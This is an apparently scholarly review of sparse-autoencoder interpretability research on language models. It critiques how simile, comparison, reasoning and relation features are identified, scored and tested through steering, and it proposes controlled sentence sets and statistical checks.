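PS is then 30/35, or 0.857, and PN is 30/40, or 0.75, so the FRC is 0.80. The FRC is a harmonic mean, so it is low whenever PS or PN is low. For example, a feature for the word "stars" might be active in only one of the 50 similes and in none of the other sentences. Its PN would be 1, but its PS would be only 0.02 and its FRC about 0.04.

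The five pairs in which the feature is on only without the simile don't enter either fraction. If there were 50 such pairs instead of five, the FRC would still be 0.80. The formulas in the earlier version do count them, because they use the overall rates. Here p₁ is the share of sentences with a simile on which the feature is on (0.8), and p₀ is the share without one (0.3):

PS = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀) = 0.71

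PN = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = 0.63

The FRC falls to 0.67. The two calculations agree only if no pair goes the wrong way.

The result also depends on the threshold for counting a feature as active. *LinguaLens* uses a median as the threshold and includes activations equal to it. A feature with zero activation on most sentences has a median of zero, so the rule, read literally, would count it as active on every sentence. Presumably the experiments left out the zeros.

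A high score is weaker evidence when the feature was chosen as the best of many. Adding a simile should be as likely to switch an unrelated feature on as off. In the example, the feature switches on or off in 35 pairs, and in 30 of them it changes in the right direction. An unrelated feature would do this well about once in 90,000 times. But each of these SAEs has about 260,000 features, so if all of them changed in 35 pairs, about three would do this well by chance. Most features activate far too rarely to change in 35 pairs, so the true number should be much lower, but researchers can easily check it.

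One check is to keep some pairs back for testing, as *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) does with a fifth of its sentence pairs. Another is to shuffle the labels. Kialy and colleagues found that the top 100 features for slang in English, Hebrew and Russian had nine in common in one layer and ten in another. In 10,000 repetitions with shuffled labels, the three languages shared 0.74 features on average and seven at most.

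*LinguaLens* also uses GPT-4o to confirm the selected features, so the selection isn't completely independent of a language model. But the prompt gives GPT-4o no option to reject a feature, so the confirmation adds little.

### What the simile pairs change

In one pair, "Her eyes shine like stars" becomes "Her eyes shine". This removes the comparison, the word "like" and the noun "stars" at once. It also shortens the sentence, so every feature has fewer tokens on which to be active.

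Using many pairs solves part of the problem. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with singular and plural verbs, where a feature that seems to track number may be preparing a progressive or perfect tense, and addresses it by using many different verbs. With similes, the noun changes from pair to pair, so a feature for "stars" drops out, but the word "like" stays the same. A feature for "like" and a feature for comparison could therefore both have an FRC of 1, and adding more pairs of this kind would not separate them.

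The scores in the earlier version only partly fit this concern. Features for past tense and causality, which usually have a visible ending or connecting word, scored 100%. Metaphor has no such marker, and on one set of pairs its feature had a necessity of 100% but a sufficiency of 68.8%, meaning it never activated without a metaphor but missed about three metaphors in ten. A cue word makes a high score easy to get, but a feature for intransitive verbs, which have no marker either, still scored 94.9%.

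Jing and colleagues also used equal numbers of English and Chinese sentences to search for features. The Chinese half would exclude a feature for the English word "like", but not one for words meaning "like" in both languages. Such features are plausible, since Neuronpedia's "similar" feature in Gemma promotes the word in five languages. In the final paper's list of Chinese phenomena, a simile is by definition a comparison marked by a word such as *xiàng* ("like"). The list has separate entries for metaphors without a comparison word and for expressions of similarity or difference. A feature that scored well on all three would be a much better candidate for a comparison feature than one selected on similes alone.

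The best evidence that the simile feature detects more than the word "like" is a pair of sentences that both contain it. Feature 75327 in layer 26 activated at 3.288 on "like" in "Her eyes sparkled like stars in the night sky", but at only 0.557 on "like" in "He looks like his father". Jing and colleagues treat the weaker activation as a by-product of earlier processing. When they calculate necessity, they exclude activations below a fifth of the maximum, which can raise a feature's score but not lower it.

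The second sentence, "He looks like his father", is also a comparison, but a literal one. A comparison feature should be strongly active on it, so the low value suggests that the feature represents something narrower, such as the figurative use of "like". Even that is uncertain, because Llama processes text from left to right. The activation on "like" can depend on "Her eyes sparkled" or "He looks", but not on "stars" or "his father", which come later. The feature may therefore be responding to the verb, or to the likelihood that a simile will follow. "He looks like a scarecrow" would produce the same activation on "like" as "He looks like his father", because the two sentences are identical up to that point. Testing whether the feature responds to the simile itself would require measuring its activation on "scarecrow" and "father".

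### Pairs that hold more fixed

Better pairs change the comparison and either keep the cue word in both sentences or use no cue word. The table compares the *LinguaLens* pair with three others and lists the sentences on which each kind of feature should be active.

| Sentence pair | Feature for "like" | Feature for similes with "like" | Comparison feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her eyes shine like stars / Her eyes shine | first only | first only | first only |
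| Her eyes look like stars / Her friends like stars | both | first only | first only |
| Her eyes look like stars / Her eyes look like her mother's | both | first only | both |
| Her eyes are stars / Her eyes are brown | neither | neither | first only |

The *LinguaLens* pair gives the same result for all three features. The second pair rules out a feature that responds only to the word, and the last two pairs distinguish a simile feature from a comparison feature. A researcher would need many examples of each pair, and could also insert cue words into unrelated sentences.

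Material for the third kind of pair already exists. *Brighter than Gold* (Niculae and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2014) studied the difference between literal comparisons and figurative ones such as "I slept like a log". Its *Dataset of figurative and literal comparisons* has 1,400 examples, mostly from Amazon reviews, in forms such as "A is _ like B", each annotated for how figurative it is. Because all of them are comparisons, they can't test for a comparison feature on their own, but they could show whether feature 75327 activates more strongly on figurative ones.

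For comparisons without a cue word, *The Geometry of Metaphor* (Li, Andersen and Lewis, 2026) uses pairs such as "The breeze is cold" and "The breeze is ice". The two sentences have nearly the same length and grammar, but "cold" and "ice" are still different words. Another pair, "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry", keeps the word that carries the metaphor and changes only what it describes, so a feature for "dry" should respond to both sentences.

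Kialy and colleagues applied the same principle to slang, using sentences about a "big fire in London" and a movie that was "straight fire". They measured features only on the word in question, which also removes the advantage of longer sentences, but they acknowledge that slang and literal uses can differ in meaning, topic and emotion. Metaphors have the same problem, since "dry wit" and "dry skin" come up in different contexts. One of Kialy and colleagues' SAEs, for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT, seems to contain feature 39505, which Neuronpedia labels "analogy and comparison". Pairs like those of Li and colleagues would therefore test that feature directly.

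Meaning is the hardest thing to hold fixed between paired sentences. *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) uses triples of sentences with matched meanings to check that a difference comes from the figurative wording and not from what the sentence asserts. It also includes literal sentences that differ in complexity. It measures activity across all layers rather than SAE features, but the same controls would work equally well here. For instance, "Her eyes shine like stars" would be better paired with "Her eyes shine very brightly" than with "Her eyes shine".

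### Raising and removing the simile feature

Jing and colleagues also tested whether the selected features affect what Llama writes. In the earlier version, raising a feature means setting its activation to 10, about three times the 3.288 recorded on "like", and removing it means setting it to zero. A language model compares two texts and picks the one in which similes are more prominent. A trial succeeds if their prominence changes in the intended direction. Random features from the same layer provide the baseline.

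| Intervention | Success with the simile feature | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|
| Raising | 72% | 52% |
| Removing | 48% | 52% |

Because the judge compares two texts, an intervention that does nothing should succeed about half the time, and interventions on random features succeeded at roughly that rate. Raising the simile feature succeeded more often, but removing it did not.

To combine the results, Jing and colleagues first normalise them with the same formulas as sufficiency and necessity. For raising, the gain over random features is divided by the largest gain possible:

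E_raise = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.417

For removal, it is divided by the success rate of the simile feature:

E_remove = (0.48 − 0.52) / 0.48 = −0.083

The feature intervention confidence (FIC) is the harmonic mean of these two. A harmonic mean makes little sense with a negative number, so the paper replaces any negative effect with half its absolute value, here 0.042. This formula gives an FIC of 0.076, or 7.6%, but the paper reports 6.9%.

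The absolute value is a bigger problem than the discrepancy. If removing the simile feature had worked exactly as well as removing random features, the score would have been zero. It is above zero only because removing the simile feature worked slightly worse. If removal had succeeded in only 24% of trials, the score would have risen to 49. The score of 6.9 is therefore no evidence that removal had even a small effect in the intended direction. The two separate effects are much more informative.

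Both are also imprecise. All the success rates in the paper's table are multiples of 4%, which suggests 25 trials per condition. If so, raising succeeded in 18 trials, compared with 13 for random features, and removal succeeded in 12, compared with 13. The 95% interval for the difference is about −6 to 46 percentage points for raising and about −32 to 24 for removal. The experiment was too small to establish that raising works or that removal doesn't. Reliably detecting a difference of 20 points would take about 90 trials per condition.

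The judge may also have measured vividness as well as similes. Its instructions define the prominence of similes partly by rich imagery and vivid text, so a vivid text could win without containing a simile. In one published example, Llama was prompted for a sentence about winter. With the feature raised, it wrote about the weight of its breath and added "It's an icy haze". Jing and colleagues count this as a simile, but it is closer to a metaphor. They also note that the normal output was more vivid than the output with the feature removed, and conclude that the feature contributes to vividness as well. It is similarly unclear whether feature 12558 in Gemma represents similes or vividness, since one explainer labelled it as vivid imagery and two others as similes.

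### Why removal might have no effect

Jing and colleagues found that changing only a few features may have little effect on the output. They think this is probably because several features across several layers represent each linguistic phenomenon, so the others can compensate if one is removed. Another possibility is that Llama doesn't need the feature to write similes. The feature could be active whenever a simile occurs, and even make similes more likely when raised far above its normal level, without playing any part in how the model normally produces them.

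Layer 26 has four features closely related to similes. Jing and colleagues changed one to four of them at a time, with 200 trials of raising and 200 of removal, and GPT-4o judged the results. As the number of features increased, removal succeeded more often and raising less often, but the same happened with random features. Jing and colleagues attribute this trend to deteriorating text. The simile features' advantage over random features did not change significantly.

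If the four features had shared a function, removing all of them should have had a clearly larger effect than removing one. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng et al., 2025) reports this pattern for some languages, which have several features that work together and have more effect when removed jointly than one at a time. The simile result therefore counts against a shared function among these four features. Features in other layers may still compensate for the removal, or the relevant information may be in the part of the model's activity that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

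Work on related phenomena makes sharing more plausible. Kialy and colleagues found no single feature that captured slang well. The most balanced one was right 96.6% of the time it was active, but it was active on only 24% of slang tokens. For metaphor, Li and colleagues looked for a group of directions in the residual stream instead of an SAE feature. Replacing a 16-dimensional part of the activity at layer 11 in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B reversed the model's judgement of whether a sentence was literal or metaphorical in 79% of held-out cases. But judging a metaphor is a different task from writing a simile, and the 16 dimensions may encode the answer "metaphoric" rather than the comparison itself.

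The removal could also have failed because Llama wasn't going to write a simile anyway, in which case the result doesn't settle the dispute. The judge would have been choosing between two texts without a simile. The published examples suggest that this happened. The normal output for winter contains no simile, and when the prompt asked for a simile about love, Llama wrote "Love is the burning passion of a summer night", which is a metaphor. A fairer test would use only prompts that the unmodified model answers with a simile.

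The other possible explanation is timing. Feature 75327 is active on "like", but the model predicts that word one step earlier, while processing "sparkled". Unless the feature is already active there, removing it can't prevent the simile from starting and could only affect what comes next, perhaps by making "stars" less likely. Raising the feature throughout the text also affects the earlier step, so it could produce similes even if removing the feature never prevented any. Researchers could test this by comparing what the model writes after "Her eyes sparkled like" with and without the feature. The same distinction between being able to change an output and being needed for it arises when researchers steer four-term analogies.

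### A metaphor followed through the layers

*LinguaLens* includes one example of a metaphor without a cue word, a sentence in which "fire" stands for the sun but the word "sun" does not appear. In layer 6, a feature for fire is active and a feature for the sun is not. In layer 15, the fire feature is weaker and the sun feature is active. Jing and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers map the fire to the sun.

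This is closer to what a comparison requires than anything in the simile experiments, because it involves the two things being compared and no comparison word. It also fits reasonably well with Li and colleagues' results, which located metaphor information at layer 11 of a version of the same model. But one feature is about fire and the other about the sun. Neither is a comparison feature, and a model could connect them without having a general feature for comparison or metaphor.

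The sun feature might also activate without the model making a comparison. Jing and colleagues report the same pattern for pronouns. In layer 15, a pronoun activates the feature for "apple", the thing it refers to. The model may similarly use the rest of the sentence to work out that "a ball of fire" refers to the sun. A control would replace "fire" with a word that suggests no likeness. If "a ball of something rose over the sea" activated the sun feature as strongly as "a ball of fire rose over the sea", the context would be enough to explain the result. If "fire" produced a stronger response, the reason could still be that "fire" and "sun" often occur together. Ruling that out would require a set of less familiar metaphors.

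## Telling a comparison from the words that signal it

Jing and colleagues' simile pairs remove the comparison and the word "like" together, so they can't show which of the two a feature responds to. It may be the word, because "like" recurs across comparisons while the things compared almost always differ, and an SAE can represent something constant more efficiently than something that keeps changing.

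Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, worked this idea out mathematically and tested features that seemed to represent reasoning. Written reasoning has cue words too, such as "wait" and "therefore", so the same problem arises with comparison features. However, the study tested no comparison features, so its percentages don't apply to them.

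### Why an SAE may keep the cue and lose the rest

Ma and colleagues describe a model's activity on a piece of reasoning as a vector with two parts:

h = a·v₁ + b·g

The direction v₁ represents a cue that is the same in every passage, such as "wait", and a is the cue's strength. The vector g represents everything that differs between passages, such as wording and the order of steps. It is random, spreads evenly over k − 1 other directions and has an average squared length of 1, so b sets its strength. For comparisons, v₁ could represent the word "like", and g could represent the particular things a writer compares.

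The SAE in this model has one feature for each of the k mutually perpendicular directions. Its activations z minimise the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty with weight λ. The best activation for each direction is the vector's strength in that direction moved λ/2 closer to zero, or zero if the strength is below λ/2. The cue lies in a single direction, so it loses only λ/2 in total. The varied content has only a little strength in each of its many directions, so most of it falls below λ/2 and is set to zero.

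The theorem limits how much of the varied content can survive on average:

E‖z₂…z_k‖² ≤ b² · √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

Here u is the cut-off λ/2 divided by the typical strength of the content in one direction. The more directions the content varies in, the less of it a sparse code keeps, and the loss is exponential in the number of directions.

Suppose a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.4. The cue's activation is 0.8, however many directions there are. If the content varies in 4 directions, its typical strength in each is 0.5, and about half of its squared length survives. If it varies in 100 directions, its typical strength in each is 0.1, half the cut-off, and about 1% survives. (The theorem's limit for this case is 5.4%.)

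Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK SAEs. With ten active features and 1,000 directions of variation, the SAE keeps at most 17% of the content on average, but it keeps the full cue if the cue is stronger than the tenth-largest piece of content.

Ma and colleagues present the model to motivate their experiments, not to describe how SAEs train. Real SAEs have to learn their directions, which overlap, and real content is spread unevenly. Writers often compare eyes to stars, so an SAE could learn features for "eyes" and "stars" and capture much of such a simile's content with two activations.

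For comparison features, the theorem's most important assumption is that passages share nothing except the cue. A language model might have its own signal for "one thing is being likened to another", present in every comparison. That signal would be as constant as the word "like", so the SAE would keep it too. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect features for comparison words, but it can't rule out features for comparison itself, because it assumes no such signal exists.

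### Inserting cue words into unrelated text

The experiments began with the usual way of finding reasoning features, which is to compare activations on reasoning with activations on other text. The reasoning came from worked solutions to hard maths problems or from explained answers to general questions. The other text came from the Pile. Ma and colleagues cut both into passages of 64 tokens, took each feature's highest activation in each passage and calculated Cohen's d:

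d = (mean on reasoning − mean on other text) / pooled standard deviation

By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If the activations followed bell curves, a random reasoning passage would have a higher activation than a random non-reasoning passage 71% of the time at a d of 0.8, and 56% of the time at a d of 0.2.

Ma and colleagues took up to 100 features with the largest differences in each of 22 configurations, which covered six models, several layers, both kinds of reasoning text and two alternative ways of ranking features. For each feature, they found the tokens that activated it most. They then inserted three of these tokens, or one or two short phrases, into passages from the Pile and measured d again, this time between passages with and without the insertion. They tried eight ways of inserting the words and classified each feature by the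 largest effect:

| Class | Effect of insertion | Share of features in the 14 main configurations | Share in 4 configurations with Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | d of at least 0.8 | 23–66% | 1–8% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 6–16% | 4–18% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 14–25% | 29–36% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | 10–55% | 44–57% |

In the main configurations, which used Gemma 3 models and a DeepSeek model, between 45% and 90% of the features responded at least weakly to the inserted tokens. On the two Gemma 2 models, roughly half responded, most of them weakly. The Gemma 2 results are relevant here because two of the best-known candidates from Neuronpedia, the "analogy and comparison" feature 39505 and the simile feature 12558, come from versions of Gemma-2-9B. Ma and colleagues did not test either of them, but few of the features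 they did test in that model were strongly token-driven.

A feature can also respond to inserted tokens without being fully explained by them. In layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, the mean activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 with inserted tokens and 558 on reasoning. The medians were 26, 69 and 144. The inserted tokens seem to account for nearly all of the difference in means, but only about a third of the difference in medians, which better reflect a typical feature.

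### Counterexamples written by a language model

Ma and colleagues then examined features that had not responded to the inserted tokens, up to 20 in each configuration. Google's Gemini 3 Pro read the passages that activated a feature most and proposed what it detected. It also wrote ordinary text that should activate the feature by mistake, and paraphrases of the reasoning that should fail to activate it. Ordinary text counted as a false alarm if it activated the feature above half of its maximum on reasoning, and a paraphrase counted as a miss if activation was below 5% of that maximum. The search ended once there were three of each, or after ten rounds.

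To qualify as a reasoning feature, a feature had to be much more active on reasoning than on other text, stay inactive on text that had the usual phrases but no reasoning, and stay active on paraphrases that kept the reasoning. None of the 248 features examined in the main configurations qualified, nor did any in the additional ones. One Gemma-3-4B feature, for example, was active on "First, I need to" in worked solutions, but also in a passage beginning "First, I need to catch my breath".

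Ma and colleagues also amplified three candidate features in Gemma-3-12B while it answered test questions. They describe the changes as minimal, but accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. They rightly give this experiment little weight, because amplifying a feature for "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often and reconsider its answers even if the feature represented only the word.

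### Whether the criteria are too strict

Some counterexamples are debatable. In one false alarm, the narrator works out whether a car's tyres need air by looking up the recommended pressure, which many people would call reasoning. Some paraphrases also lost the reasoning they were supposed to keep. One turned a writer's plan for discussing the ethics of AI into a flat statement about where the risks are greatest, and a reasoning feature should be inactive on that statement. Other counterexamples are convincing. A paraphrase about a girl who has 7 stickers and gives away 4 keeps the original's subtraction but drops the first-person planning, and the feature was inactive on it.

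Three errors of each kind also seems like a low threshold for rejecting a feature. With five attempts per round, a feature that gave a false alarm on only 10% of the texts written to fool it would have an 89% chance of giving at least three false alarms over ten rounds. But according to the paper's figures, 75% of features needed only one or two rounds, so at least 30% of the attempts to fool them had worked. Features that fail this often are not reliable detectors of reasoning.

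A more serious problem is the lack of a positive control. Ma and colleagues did not put a feature with an uncontroversial meaning, such as one for a place name, through the same procedure. If that feature had also failed, the result would be evidence about SAE features in general more than about reasoning. Gemini also generated the interpretation, the counterexamples and the final verdict, so the procedure depends heavily on how one model identifies reasoning.

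The insertion test could be too strict for comparison features in another way. The word "like" raises the probability of a comparison, so even a good comparison feature might respond weakly to it before the rest of the sentence shows whether there is one. A weak response to an inserted "like" should count against the feature only if real comparisons don't produce a much stronger response.

The criteria are reasonable for testing whether a single feature represents reasoning and nothing else, but too strict for testing whether a feature carries some information about reasoning. Ma and colleagues accept this limit. Their results don't rule out features that combine a cue with some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning that is spread over many features.

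### Four kinds of sentence

To adapt the test to comparison, a researcher can vary the comparison and the cue separately, which gives four kinds of sentence. The activations in this table are invented, and each stands for an average over many sentences of that kind:

| Feature | Comparison with cue: "her eyes shine like stars" | Comparison without cue: "the atom is a small solar system" | Cue without comparison: "I like stars" | Neither: "I saw the stars" |
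|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison-word feature | 6.0 | 0.3 | 5.6 | 0.1 |
| Comparison feature | 5.2 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Feature for similes with "like" | 5.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The effect of comparison is the average increase when a sentence gains a comparison and the cue stays the same. For the comparison-word feature, this is the average of 6.0 − 5.6 and 0.3 − 0.1, which is 0.3. For the same feature, the effect of the cue is the average of 6.0 − 0.3 and 5.6 − 0.1, which is 5.6. For the comparison feature, the effect of comparison is 4.4 and the effect of the cue is 0.6.

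The simile feature responds when a comparison and a cue occur together, but to neither alone. Its effects of 2.5 for comparisons and 2.9 for cues don't show this, because a feature that responded to each separately could have the same effects. The interaction, which is the cue's effect in comparisons minus its effect elsewhere, does show it. It is (5.5 − 0.3) − (0.7 − 0.1), or 4.6, for the simile feature, and below 0.5 for the other two.

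Simply contrasting passages with and without comparisons would not show any of this. Suppose 90% of the passages with a comparison contain a cue word, and 10% of the others do. The comparison-word feature would then have an average activation of 5.4 on passages with a comparison and 0.7 on the others, a difference of 4.8 when calculated from the unrounded averages. The difference would be 4.9 for the comparison feature and 4.8 for the simile feature. A researcher who ranked features by this difference could not tell the three apart.

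The sentences need some care. In "I like stars", the word "like" is a verb, and in similes it is usually a preposition. A feature for the preposition would pass as a simile feature if all the sentences without a comparison used the verb. Sentences such as "it looks like rain" and "people like that have no patience" would catch it. The topic should also stay as constant as possible. One set could be:

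- The atom is like a small solar system.
- The atom is a small solar system.
- Astronomers would like a small solar system.
- Astronomers found a small solar system.

All four sentences end in the same words, so a feature for astronomy should respond to all of them. Using many sets on different subjects would rule out a feature for atoms. Researchers should report both the activation on the last word and the highest activation in the sentence, since a comparison-word feature may be active only on "like".

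Sentences that contain a cue but no comparison serve as near-miss negatives when scoring a label. Comparisons without a cue test what the feature misses. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature for a word may not activate when the wording changes, so failing to activate on these comparisons is evidence against the label "comparisons" but not against "the word 'like'".

A researcher could adapt the insertion test in the same way, by inserting "like" into some unrelated passages and a whole comparison without a cue word into others. The feature's response to the whole comparison would be the standard that Ma and colleagues' test lacks. If the response to "like" alone were nearly as strong, the feature would mainly be responding to the word.

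### A similar test on reasoning

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Beyond Token Scale*, although it was also about reasoning. They point out that "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" changes a plan without using the word "wait", while "Please wait by the entrance" uses the word but doesn't change a plan.

DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote 500 passages for each of five kinds of reasoning, including planning, causal explanation and backtracking (giving up one approach for another). For each kind, Wang and colleagues used 400 passages to choose one feature. DeepSeek then wrote two new versions of each of the other 100, one with the reasoning but no cue words and one with cue words but no reasoning. Wang and colleagues used passages from the Pile as text with neither the reasoning nor the cue words, and set each feature's threshold so that it gave a false alarm on at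 most 5% of them.

One study compared two kinds of SAE on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B: ordinary SAEs, which rebuild the activity on each token, and chunk-level SAEs, which rebuild the average activity over 32 to 512 tokens. In passages that showed backtracking without cue words, features from two ordinary SAEs detected fewer than 5% of cases, while a feature from a chunk-level SAE detected 66%. Averaging may explain the difference, because a cue word that occurs once in 128 tokens adds little to the average, while something present throughout the chunk keeps its full strength. A chunk-level SAE might therefore suit analogies that run for a whole paragraph, though it could not show which words a feature depended on.

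The test was harder for the ordinary SAEs because the versions without cue words left out the words that had activated their features, while the versions with only cue words kept them. This makes the comparison between the two kinds of SAE less fair, but the results are still good evidence that the ordinary features depended on particular words.

Wang and colleagues also average the share of cue-free passages a feature detects and the share of cue-only passages it rejects. A feature that was never active would score 50%, because it would miss every cue-free passage and reject every cue-only one. The two ordinary SAEs scored below that, at 46.6% and 25.9%. Several chunk-level SAEs scored between 59% and 64%, which is only moderately above it.

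### When a more specific feature takes over

A comparison feature can also fail by staying inactive on an obvious comparison. One cause is feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a more general one on some inputs. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives the example of India and Asia. Any text about India is also about Asia, so an SAE may learn one feature for India and another for Asia except India.

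The sparsity penalty favors a simile feature that also includes the comparison direction. Suppose that a metaphor adds a comparison direction p to the model's activity, and that a simile with "like" adds both p and a simile direction s, where p and s are perpendicular and have length one. If each direction has its own feature, a simile activates both features at strength 1, and the penalty is 2λ. But the SAE could instead give the simile feature the direction (p + s)/√2. That feature alone would then reconstruct the simile with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ.

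The comparison feature then has to be inactive on similes. Its encoder can achieve this by subtracting the strength along s from the strength along p, which gives 1 for a metaphor and 0 for a simile. Reconstruction is equally good whether the feature is active or inactive on similes, so training favours the inactive version, which has a lower sparsity penalty. The feature would then be active on "the atom is a small solar system" and inactive on "her eyes shine like stars".

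In the four-sentence test, such a feature might have activations of 0.4, 4.6, 0.1 and 0.2, in the table's order. A search that used only similes with "like" would discard it, although it might be the SAE's closest thing to a comparison feature. Its interaction would be about −4, so a strongly negative interaction suggests that a feature for "like" similes may have absorbed part of a broader one.

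The main evidence for absorption comes from spelling. *A is for Absorption* (2024) compares SAE features for a word's first letter with linear probes, simple classifiers trained directly on the model's activity. The features varied widely in how many words they correctly detected and how many they wrongly included, and no SAE matched the probes. In one case, the first-letter feature was inactive on a word that started with its letter, while another feature carried the letter information and affected the model's output. Adjusting the SAE's settings reduced the problem but did not remove it.

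Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculated when the general feature should win instead. They consider a family such as fruit, with apple, banana and pear as members, and an SAE that pays a penalty λ for each active feature. If k members are present and each differs from the family direction by an amount α, a single family feature is cheaper when

λ > α²k / (k − 1)

The changeover between separate features and one family feature should come where their penalties are equal. Separate features for the members have a total penalty of kλ, while one family feature has a penalty of λ plus an error of α²k for the details it leaves out. This formula predicted the changeover to within 15% in all 30 settings of a test on artificial data.

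If only one member of a family is present, a general feature never gives a lower loss than a specific one, because the specific feature has the same sparsity penalty and leaves no reconstruction error. A sentence usually makes one comparison of one kind. So if comparisons form a family in this sense, training does little to favour a general comparison feature when the SAE has room for separate ones for "like" similes, "as" similes and metaphors.

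Researchers can check for absorption with a probe. The method in *On the transferability* is to find words on which the main feature fails but the probe succeeds, and then look for another active feature whose direction is close to the probe's. For comparisons, a researcher could train the probe on all four kinds of sentence, so that cue words would not help it. If the comparison feature missed a simile that the probe detected, and a feature for "like" similes was active and aligned with the probe, absorption would be the likely explanation. If the probe also missed the simile, the information might not be in a form that a simple classifier can use.

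### How often features miss similar text

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often features fail to activate on text where they should, whatever the cause. A feature's sensitivity is the probability that it activates on text similar to the text that activated it before. Tian and colleagues collected 15 short examples for each feature and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new texts like them. The sensitivity score is the share of those ten texts that activate the feature.

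The prompt did not include the feature's label. In early trials, including it made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues attribute this to labels that were too general or imprecise.

In an SAE with about a million features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, most features scored well. But of 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they missed at least half of the similar texts. Of those, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. Individual scores are rough because each feature was tested on only ten texts. A measured sensitivity of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about 0.24 to 0.76.

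The misses don't seem to come from badly written texts. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it.

Sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 in those with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. The trend held for seven SAE designs, including one meant to avoid the problems of large SAEs. A narrower SAE may therefore be a better place to start looking for a general comparison feature.

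High sensitivity would not show that a feature detects comparisons regardless of wording. If all 15 examples contained "like", GPT-4.1-mini would probably write ten more texts with "like", and a feature that detects only comparison words could score 1. The examples also extend only ten tokens to either side of the active token. Tian and colleagues excluded features that depended on longer passages, so they could easily have excluded a feature for extended analogies.

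In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used paraphrases instead, which do change the wording. They trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 and measured how often a feature that was active on a text stayed active on its paraphrase. For rare features, the rate fell from 0.650 to 0.585 as the SAE grew from 3,072 features with 32 active to 12,288 with 128 active. For common features, it fell only from 0.998 to 0.956.

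Huang and colleagues varied the number of active features and the SAE width separately. Raising the number of active features from 32 to 128 lowered the rate for rare features by 14.8 percentage points on average, while changing the width made a difference of less than two points. Tian and colleagues, however, found that sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs and higher when more features were active. The studies differ in too many ways to say which result holds for comparison features. Tian and colleagues' largest SAEs were far wider and used a threshold for each feature instead of a fixed number of active features. Huang and colleagues also defined rare features as those active on 0.5 to 5% of inputs and left out anything rarer, while most of the comparison candidates on Neuronpedia are active on less than 0.5% of tokens.

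Huang and colleagues' explanation still applies to any TopK SAE. Only a fixed number of features can be active at once, so a small change in wording can push one out even if the meaning it responds to is still there. Features closest to the cut-off dropped out in 94.1% of cases, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. One feature ranked 128th, the last place allowed, and fell to 155th after a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content.

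Jing and colleagues' SAEs for Llama also keep only 128 features per token, so their simile features could drop out in the same way. When a candidate feature is inactive on "the atom is a small solar system", a researcher should check its score before the cut-off. If the score is just below the cut-off, the feature responded to the metaphor but other features scored higher. A score no higher than on the literal sentence "astronomers found a small solar system" would be much better evidence than inactivity alone that the feature needs the word "like".

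## Looking for features of a relation, such as opposite or capital city

A comparison feature active on "the atom is a small solar system" would not identify what the atom and the solar system have in common. That requires features for relations, which are hard to find by searching for cue words or promoted tokens. A text can put "hot" beside "cold" without any word for how they are related. A feature for "opposite of" should make "large" more likely after "small" and "cold" more likely after "hot", so it may not promote a fixed set of tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) makes the general point that a feature can have a coherent effect without pushing the output in one fixed direction. The best evidence for relation features therefore comes from changing them and observing what the model does.

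### Opposites and capitals in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" by giving it the same unfinished sentence in English, French and Chinese. They traced the answer with transcoder features. In the middle layers, on the last token before the answer, they found a group of features that are active just before the model predicts an antonym. When they asked for a synonym of "small" in English, they found a similar group for synonyms at the same depth.

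The researchers then suppressed the antonym group and activated the synonym group. Both groups came from English prompts, yet Claude gave a synonym in the right language each time. In another experiment, they kept the antonym features and replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", and Claude gave an opposite of "hot" in each language. These results are good evidence that Claude represents the relation separately from the word it applies to, because the researchers could change either one and keep the other.

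The synonym features changed the answer only when they were made about four times as active as on their own prompt, which is unnaturally strong, and the main experiment used six times. All the encoder directions in the two groups have positive dot products with each other, so similar contexts tend to activate both groups. Their decoder directions are at most slightly opposed, so neither group is simply the reverse of the other.

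However, all three prompts name the relation, so the antonym features could be responding to the word "opposite" and its translations, much as the comparison-word feature responds to comparison words. "Hot is to cold as big is to" would be a better test because it contains the relation without naming it.

The same researchers studied capitals with the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". Suppressing the "capital" features weakened a group of "say a capital" features but left the Texas features largely unchanged. Suppressing the Dallas features did the reverse. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, Claude answered "Sacramento".

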